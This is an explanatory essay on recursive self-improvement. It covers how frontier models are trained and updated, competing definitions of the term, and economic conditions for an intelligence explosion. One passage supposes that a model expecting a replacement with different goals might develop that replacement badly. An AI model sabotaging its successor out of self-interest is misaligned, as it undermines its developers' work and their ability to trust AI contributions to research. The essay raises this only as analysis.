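# Recursive self-improvement and the retraining of AI models

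## How a frontier model is built and updated

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help make the next ones. A form of this loop already exists in the leading laboratories, where staff routinely use today's models to write the code and run the experiments for developing the models that will replace them. How fast the loop can run depends on which part of the system is being built or changed. Training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can take months, while changing the software around it can take an afternoon.

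### From random weights to a base model

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in a neural network influences the others. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so the untrained network produces noise. A training program then feeds in text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, from which training can later resume or branch off in a new direction.

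Companies at the frontier say little about how long each stage takes, so the clearest recent account comes from a smaller, fully open project at the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The larger model has 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, it trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and computer code. Its only task was to predict the next token, and nobody labeled the text or marked its answers. A model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason during this stage because these help it predict.

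Mid-training continues the same task on different data. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens of their best material, heavy on mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning, in two parallel runs whose weights they then merged. A short stage on long documents increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to about 65,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives. A user who asks it a question may get back a list of further questions.

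### From base model to product

Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. *Olmo 3* describes three steps. The model first imitated worked examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. Post-training is less settled than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues ran the imitation step at four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about another half day evaluating the results and choosing a checkpoint.

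Bigger developers add more training steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models from one base model, in areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, and then training a single model to match all of them. Engineers call this last step distillation.

The table shows the times for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model alongside the GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) that *EngGPT2* (2026) reports for another small open model.

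| Stage | Olmo 3 32B, time elapsed | EngGPT2, GPU-hours and approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.5 days | 235,000 (93%) |
| Mid-training | 1.5 days | 12,000 (5%) |
| Long-document training | 1 day | 2,000 (1%) |
| Post-training | 9 days | 4,000 (2%) |

Pretraining takes most of the effort in both cases, but developers choose how to divide effort between stages, and that division has been changing. The coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post relaying Cursor's own disclosure. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a similar general shift: until about 2023 progress came mainly from more pretraining, and since then developers have applied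 large amounts of reinforcement learning to models they had already pretrained.

The Olmo run took about 56 days from start to finish on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes developing the training recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the larger one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending rather than the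 amount of computation, but final runs are clearly the smaller expense at all three companies. An AI system that helps with research therefore has plenty to work on before the final run begins.

After post-training, the company tests the model, and outside evaluators often do too. Engineers then place it in a harness made up of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it search the web, edit files or work through a long task. Finally, the company serves the model to users, which also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models.

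From this point the weights stay fixed, and a user who praises an answer does not change them. Transformer explains that when a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, it is reading notes that the software keeps in a separate database. Developers may well use the praise in a later round of training, but that round produces a new set of weights, which needs its own tests before it replaces the old one.

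### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer does. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

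Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of compute to train a model that reaches a certain test score. A year later, a better training method reaches the same score with 25 units, so algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The laboratory has also bought more chips, and its next run uses 500 units. The effective compute of that run is 500 × 4 = 2,000 units at the old efficiency. That is twenty times the compute of the original run, although the chips did only five times as much arithmetic.

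The fivefold growth in this example is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips explain a modest part of this growth, since performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

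The fourfold gain in efficiency is invented, and real values are much harder to determine. Even "training compute" is not clearly defined. Epoch AI points out that when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total. Analysts also disagree about how much of recent progress comes from better methods. The *Trends in AI* dashboard describes progress as dominated by scale, while the essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% or 80% of the total. The split matters for self-improvement because an AI system working as a researcher might find a better method within a week, whereas more chips have to be manufactured.

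### Four places to improve a system

Developers can improve an AI system by retraining the model from scratch, training an existing model further, changing its harness, or making it run more efficiently. Transformer overstates the need for full retraining when it says that developers who want a model to learn something new must train it again from scratch on the old and new data together.

A new base model is the slowest and most expensive of these. The developer starts again from random weights, so everything can change, including the network's design. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to the others), a new method for adjusting the weights, and pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that pretraining takes months on tens of thousands of chips, according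 to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

Finished models can arrive more often than that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an outside review by METR, a safety research organisation, which found three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. Training runs can overlap, and a finished run need not have started from random weights, so these dates do not show that anyone can now pretrain a frontier model in a month or two.

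Further training of an existing model starts from a checkpoint and keeps most of what is in it. After releasing *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training took roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, about a twelfth of what the whole original model had needed. Cursor can update its Composer model much faster, producing a new checkpoint every five hours by training on signals from how programmers respond to the model.

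The five-hour figure measures how often the weights change, not how much better they get. Larger gains from an old base model seem to need more work. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and improved the result with more training on harder tasks. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's flagship models to post-training alone. Updating a model this way therefore takes anywhere from hours for a small adjustment to weeks or months for a substantial one.

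Changing the harness does not change the model's weights. An engineer can rewrite a prompt, add a tool that runs tests, or let several copies of the model check each other's work, and see within minutes whether it helps. Proper testing and release take perhaps days, as with other software. The harness affects performance enough that the Coding Agent Index, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores models together with their harnesses. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65 at a high reasoning setting in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and that in Cursor's harness it scored lower than Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Reasoning settings also affect these scores, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

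Engineers can also make a finished model run more efficiently by rewriting the low-level code that moves numbers through the chips, storing weights in fewer bits, or processing many users' requests together. This is separate from algorithmic efficiency, which concerns the compute needed for training. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes an effort to get the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model running correctly and quickly on four AMD MI250 accelerators. By September 18, 2026, within months of the model's release, the server was producing about 89 tokens a second for a single request and about 1,327 a second in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Such work typically takes weeks or months, though a single fix can go live in a day.

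A laboratory that halves the cost of running its model can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If those copies do research, the laboratory has doubled its supply of AI researchers, although each copy is no cleverer on any one question. The lower cost also lets a model spend longer on a hard problem for the same money. Epoch AI notes that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly over time.

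The four overlap somewhat. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of text in context, the larger V4 model needs only 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, even though it uses more of its weights at each step. This is a gain in running efficiency, but it came largely from a new attention mechanism that DeepSeek built into a new base model, and faster serving code could not have produced it.

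Companies also still plan around pretraining. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 to slow down for safety, it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. A harness can change in a day and a checkpoint in five hours. If AI is improving AI, why does so much still depend on training a new model?

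## What recursive self-improvement means and what it would require

Early writers on recursive self-improvement imagined a machine that redesigns its own mind directly, without a training run. Today's AI systems cannot do this, so improving them still depends heavily on training new models.

### From Good's argument to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such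 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Everything in Good's argument follows from his definition except the explosion itself. A machine that designs a slightly better machine after ten years of work satisfies his premises, and so does one that designs a vastly better machine in a week. The computer scientist J. S. Hall similarly pointed out that if people can build a machine that is their equal, that machine can presumably build another equal, but it does not follow that either can keep improving without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This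 is an empirical claim, and it could be false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", proposed a mechanism for Good's machine. In 2007 he described a "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, starting from minimal intelligence and eventually passing the human level. Yudkowsky was more careful about the starting point, and held that self-modification helps only once the system has some intelligence to apply to it.

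A seed AI would read the code that does its thinking, find a badly written part and replace it. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's skill lies in billions of weights. Nobody, including the model, knows how to rewrite those weights by hand to make it a better researcher. A model can instead write a better training program or better training data, but somebody then has to run the training to produce new weights.

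### Three meanings in current use

People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three things. In a note published by METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill sort recent users of the term by how demanding their definitions are.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means any feedback from AI to AI progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses it this way on his blog, where he describes RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors." By this standard, RSI is already happening. The problem with this definition is that almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Blacksmiths, for example, used hammers to make better hammers.

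A much stricter meaning is full automation. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and add that "We are not there yet". The remaining meaning concerns speed. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems can keep progress accelerating while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed.

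Writers easily mix these meanings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Anthropic says it already sees. The same article reports Clark's forecast of a better-than-60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily take evidence that AI is speeding up research as evidence that AI has begun to fully train its successors. Clark has elsewhere distinguished a "prosaic" version, in which laboratories become more and more productive, from a "maximalist" one, in which an AI designs its successor alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found similar confusion in the research literature, where the vocabulary of "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lumps together very different ambitions.

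Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. AI systems might do all the research at a laboratory, yet progress could still slow because good ideas became scarce. Or people might still choose the research directions while AI sped up everything else enough for progress to keep accelerating. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008. "Recursive" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each encourage the next. Under the first definition, it is an open question whether any particular scenario is recursive; under the second, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates.

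A compiler that compiles itself is the most literal case of self-improvement, and one of the weakest. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a chip can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. If developers run an optimising compiler on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. Doing it again produces the same program, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares this to buying a single bond and spending the interest, which raises income once, whereas reinvesting the interest produces compound growth.

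Yudkowsky also proposed telling a strong loop from a weak one by imagining a windfall and asking how it would affect later growth. Intel's engineers already used computers to design chips in 2008, so in the loosest sense chips were improving chips. Yudkowsky guessed that a step that normally took eighteen months would take perhaps nineteen if the engineers were restricted to ten-year-old computers, and about seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future, which would make the loop very weak. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would string many old machines together and hardly notice the cost.

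The same test applies to a model that writes training code for its successor. There is certainly feedback, but not full automation as long as people decide which ideas to try and which results to trust. To measure acceleration, one would give a laboratory next year's model today, keep its staff and chips the same, and see how much faster it improved the model after that. This speedup is the quantity that matters, but nobody can run the experiment.

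An agent that edits its own harness comes closer to a seed AI than either of these. It rewrites the source code that governs how it works, then does the next task with the edited version. If the edits make it better at editing, there is a true feedback loop, which may not need human involvement. But a better harness only gets more out of the same model, so it is not a successor in Favaro and Clark's sense. The gains may well run out once the harness makes full use of the model's abilities.

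### Whether building a successor is improving oneself

When Claude writes code for the next Claude, the model that did the work does not improve, and a different set of weights eventually replaces it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson debated recursive self-improvement in 2008, suggested describing the process as an AI designing the next one with itself as the template, rather than as a mind operating on itself, because each iteration is in many ways a new entity.

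AI progress speeds up if better AI leads to faster research, whether the better AI is an edited version of the same program or a new one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including the people, the chips and the procedures for testing models. That system persists from one model to the next and gets better at its work, so the laboratory is a better candidate for the "self" in self-improvement than any single model.

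A program that edits itself benefits at once, while a successor has the improvement only after training, and only to the extent that training works as intended. The successor may also have different goals. Cunningham's survey quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2007 that any system acting rationally will want to improve itself. His argument is persuasive for a system that expects to keep its goals and become better at pursuing them, but much less so for a model that expects its replacement to have different goals. Such a model might even have a reason to develop the replacement badly. When the successor is a separate system, people can also inspect it before it takes over any work.

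### What the loop needs

To drive its own line of development, an AI system has to find improvements. Existing systems can do this on a modest scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A self-improvement loop would need a steady supply of such gains.

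The system also has to tell real gains from false ones, which is hard. In the 2008 discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI told to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its memories, and the programmer Hal Finney asked how "better" would be measured. A new version might store more and retrieve less, or give better answers but take longer. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and could judge the trade-off by what its other faculties needed. Language models have made the problem more concrete. Favaro and Clark describe a test in which Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. However, people had written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly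 to full-size models. A laboratory that built its next model on many such findings would compound errors as well as improvements.

Recursive self-improvement requires compute to run the AI researchers, run their experiments and train the successor. With a fixed stock of chips, using more for one of these leaves less for the others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

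The successor also needs data to learn from. Even if all these requirements are met, the loop slows down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. In his 2013 report on the economics of self-improvement, Yudkowsky treats these returns on reinvested intelligence as the central issue, and economists have since expressed them as a condition whose terms could be measured.

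### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation and apply it to algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match the prediction error of the 2019 model GPT-2. If A is the level of efficiency and "progress" is the amount added to it each year, the growth rate is progress divided by A.

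The derivation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, with everything else fixed. If A rises by 1% while the researchers and their AI tools stay the same, progress changes by d%, where d is the direct elasticity. It could be positive, because good methods help researchers find more of them, or negative, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

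The growth rate is progress divided by A, so if A rises by 1% and progress rises by d%, the growth rate changes by about d − 1 percent. The growth rate rises only if d is greater than 1. If d is 0.3, the laboratory adds slightly more efficiency each year than before, but not enough to maintain the same percentage growth.

Now let AI do some of the research. The same 1% rise in A makes AI models more capable by c%, even with no extra training compute. Each 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by r%. The route through AI therefore adds r × c percent to progress, on top of the direct effect, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

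d + (r × c) > 1

The table shows two invented cases in which d is 0.3 and c is 2. They differ only in r, how much a more capable AI speeds up research. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| | r | d + (r × c) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak loop | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 22.4 months |
| Strong loop | 0.5 | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 6.4 months |

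In the strong loop, each doubling takes about four fifths as long as the one before, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 64 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of infinite growth in a finite time. No physical process can follow such a curve to the end, so r, c or d must fall at some point. If a loop is above one for a while and then drops back, they describe it as a growth spurt, which could still be dramatic.

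Even a weak loop can produce years of useful progress. With a total of 0.7, more than half of it supplied by AI, efficiency still doubles four times in under six years. Progress slows over that time, but a laboratory can prevent this by continuing to add people and chips. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a process that improves itself should either flatline or blow up, and that anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This holds for steady exponential growth, which requires a total of exactly one if nothing comes in from outside, but not for the slowing progress that a total of 0.7 produces.

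Burtsev independently derived a similar threshold by comparing the gain to research from better AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only the part of the gain that survives testing and integration into the next model counts. Burtsev also showed that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold even if no member does so alone. For example, each unit of improvement at either of two identical laboratories might lead to 0.7 units of further improvement at that laboratory and 0.5 units at the other, through published papers, departing staff and shared tools. Each laboratory would be below the threshold of one by itself, but the total for the pair would be 1.2.

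### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, so that they can put real numbers into their condition. The condition then requires the product of three terms to exceed one: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

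The return to research is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in effort. When efficiency grows steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes the return one. They measure how capability responds to efficiency using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, this response appears to be about 6.5, meaning that tripling effective compute adds roughly seven points.

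They have almost no direct evidence on the remaining quantity, how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they solve for the value at which the loop sustains itself. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Over seven points, 15% a point compounds to nearly a tripling. The condition therefore amounts to requiring that a tripling of efficiency produce AI good enough to triple research effort.

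They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI to engineers. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated their own gain at about fourfold, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, the gain over that period would have needed to be roughly tenfold.

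The true figure may be well under 9%. The fourfold figure is staff's own estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. Research effort also includes experiments, not just output per person. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from marginally useful to very useful, so the latest points were probably worth more than the first.

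The threshold is no more certain. Published estimates of yearly growth in efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, given how much compute now goes to coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in the METR note. It helps identify which numbers are worth measuring, but its conclusion should not carry much weight because one plausible substitution can reverse it.

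Later evidence suggests a stronger loop but does not settle the matter. Two months after the calibration, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This would be expected if r were rising, but training compute was still growing over that period, and the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds compute fixed. Burtsev warns that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A laboratory can move fast because it has many chips, and a loop that has only just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

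### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion holds only if the total exceeds one and stays there long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct elasticity is well below one, and steady growth has taken ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. The route through AI therefore has to make up the difference, which is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. If d were −1, r × c would have to exceed 2. Progress would then slow down even if Chalmers's thesis were true and every gain in intelligence brought an equal gain in design ability.

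No earlier industry made products that could do its research. Improved wheat, for example, could not develop the next variety. Past elasticities therefore describe only the direct term, and they can't tell us how large the new term, from AI doing AI research, could become.

Improvement can also hit a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs a training job already uses half of what the chips can deliver, better code can at most double the job's speed. The gain also shrinks when AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each take half the compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. Total compute falls by about half, then stops falling until something improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.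 This unevenness would likely make progress come in spurts.

Some improvements may also depend on growing compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. If that holds in general, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have better algorithms than it could use. But researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for different methods.

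### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are becoming central to AI research but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that explosive self-improvement assumes that models can keep producing better models, that each generation gains more than the last, and that nothing is lost in the process. Lambert thinks friction makes all three assumptions fail.

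Much of the friction comes from agents doing only a narrow range of things well. They can reduce a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. Adding more agents does not solve this. A researcher gains a great deal from the first three or four, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Agents running on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

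Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, to show the limit on how much adding agents can speed up the work. If a tenth of the work cannot be spread across agents, even an unlimited number of them cannot make the whole more than ten times faster.

Favaro and Clark answer this kind of objection by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. If people kept only the small share of work that sets direction, each of them could steer far more research. They also doubt that judgment will remain a human task. They selected 129 cases in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because of how the cases were selected, the scores show improvement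 between models but not that Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's.

Favaro and Clark call the conservative version of their case "compounding acceleration", but it does not show that the gains would compound. If people permanently keep 5% of the work, and do it no faster, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at twentyfold. That would transform the field, but it would be a one-time gain. For the gains to keep compounding, AI has to take over the remaining 5% or make people faster at it. Lambert's objection is therefore strongest if models never learn research judgment, and much weaker if they do.

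### The argument about data

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents a dispute over whether automated researchers would have enough to learn from. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks they would not, because AI research draws on skills that people learn by experience, such as running a huge computing cluster or judging which experiments are worth the money, and much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. In his scenario, collecting useful recordings would take months, the first attempt at training on them would fail, and the delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, reports a similar shortage today, because experts have to design the tasks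 and only a limited number can be hired.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, expects AI to get past this quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible, and automated researchers would look for it. In mathematics and programming, AI can already produce its own problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on those. Reed argues that learning more efficiently from data does not help when the data does not exist, and thinks automated researchers will be weakest at inventing new ways of learning.

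The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on capability at AI research. A shortage of data about surgery or courtroom practice would limit what AI could do for the economy, but it would not slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly consider a "narrow" acceleration, confined to work that is easy to check, more likely in the near term than a broad one. Reed's objection applies to the loop only where the missing data is about research itself. AI research includes writing and testing code, which is easy to check and rich in data, but also deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next two years, which is hard to check and for which data is scarce.

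### Compute for experiments

Researchers have tried harder to measure the compute objection than any other. If every new idea needs an experiment that uses a lot of compute, then a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips will spend most of their time waiting for them. The chips matter less if the researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case a shortage of either limits total output.

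In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software intelligence explosion is possible with substitutes if the returns to research are high enough. With complements, research effort hits a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas became so much easier to find as the field advanced that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

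They estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of wages, headcount and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When they measured compute as the raw amount of arithmetic, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and researchers perfect complements.

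Both results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the price of one experiment near full size rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards those experiments, which suggests they could not do without them.

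Neither estimate is reliable. The figure of 2.58 is doubtful because, if raw arithmetic were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. The figure of −0.10 rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures, which put final training runs at under a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, suggest a very different ratio. A wrong ratio would not bias the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

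The best reply to the pessimistic estimate is that researchers rarely test ideas at full size. If they can predict a large model's behaviour from an experiment a thousandth as big, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. The Olmo 3 team, for example, developed its recipe on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu treat the skill of extrapolating from small experiments as fixed, but an AI that steadily improved at it would ease the bottleneck without more chips, unless the most important improvements appear only at full size. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some do.

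## Which new models are trained from scratch and which continue an old one

The training histories that some developers publish show that not every improvement requires training a whole new model. Of seven DeepSeek releases between December 2024 and October 2026, only three appear to have started from random weights. Arguments about how fast recursive self-improvement can run often assume that a laboratory trains a new model for every improvement, so that each round takes months.

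### What counts as a new model

Full retraining starts from random weights. A developer can do less by pretraining an existing model further, usually on different data (continued pretraining), by redoing only its post-training, or by changing only the harness.

Companies can sell the result of any of these under a new name, even if only the harness has changed. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of a DeepSeek model that comes with DeepSeek's own documentation, gives scores for the same weights in eight harnesses. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the model solved 65.5% of the problems in one harness and 74.2% in another. A customer who saw only the scores could easily think the second came from a better model.

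Distilled models are harder to classify. Classifying any release requires knowing which weights its training started from, but the word "distilled" describes only where the training examples came from. A small model that learns to imitate a large one may start from random weights or from the weights of an older small model.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek's technical reports and model cards, with some help from outside sources, are enough to reconstruct the history of its main models.

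| Release | Date | Starting weights | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Random | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | V3 base model | 0.84 trillion tokens, new post-training |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | V3.1 base model | 0.95 trillion tokens, new attention mechanism, new post-training |
| V4 preview | April 2026 | Random (inferred) | 32 to 33 trillion tokens, new architecture |
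| V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | V4-Flash | New post-training |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Random | 45 trillion tokens, new architecture |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | V4.1-Flash (inferred) | Updated weights, same architecture |

The figure of 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 comes from a third-party guide to *DeepSeek-V4*. For V3.1, DeepSeek returned to the original V3 base model and trained it further on long documents, without changing the network's structure. It used 630 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000, ten times as much as V3 had received at that length, and then 209 billion in sequences of 128,000, about three times as much.

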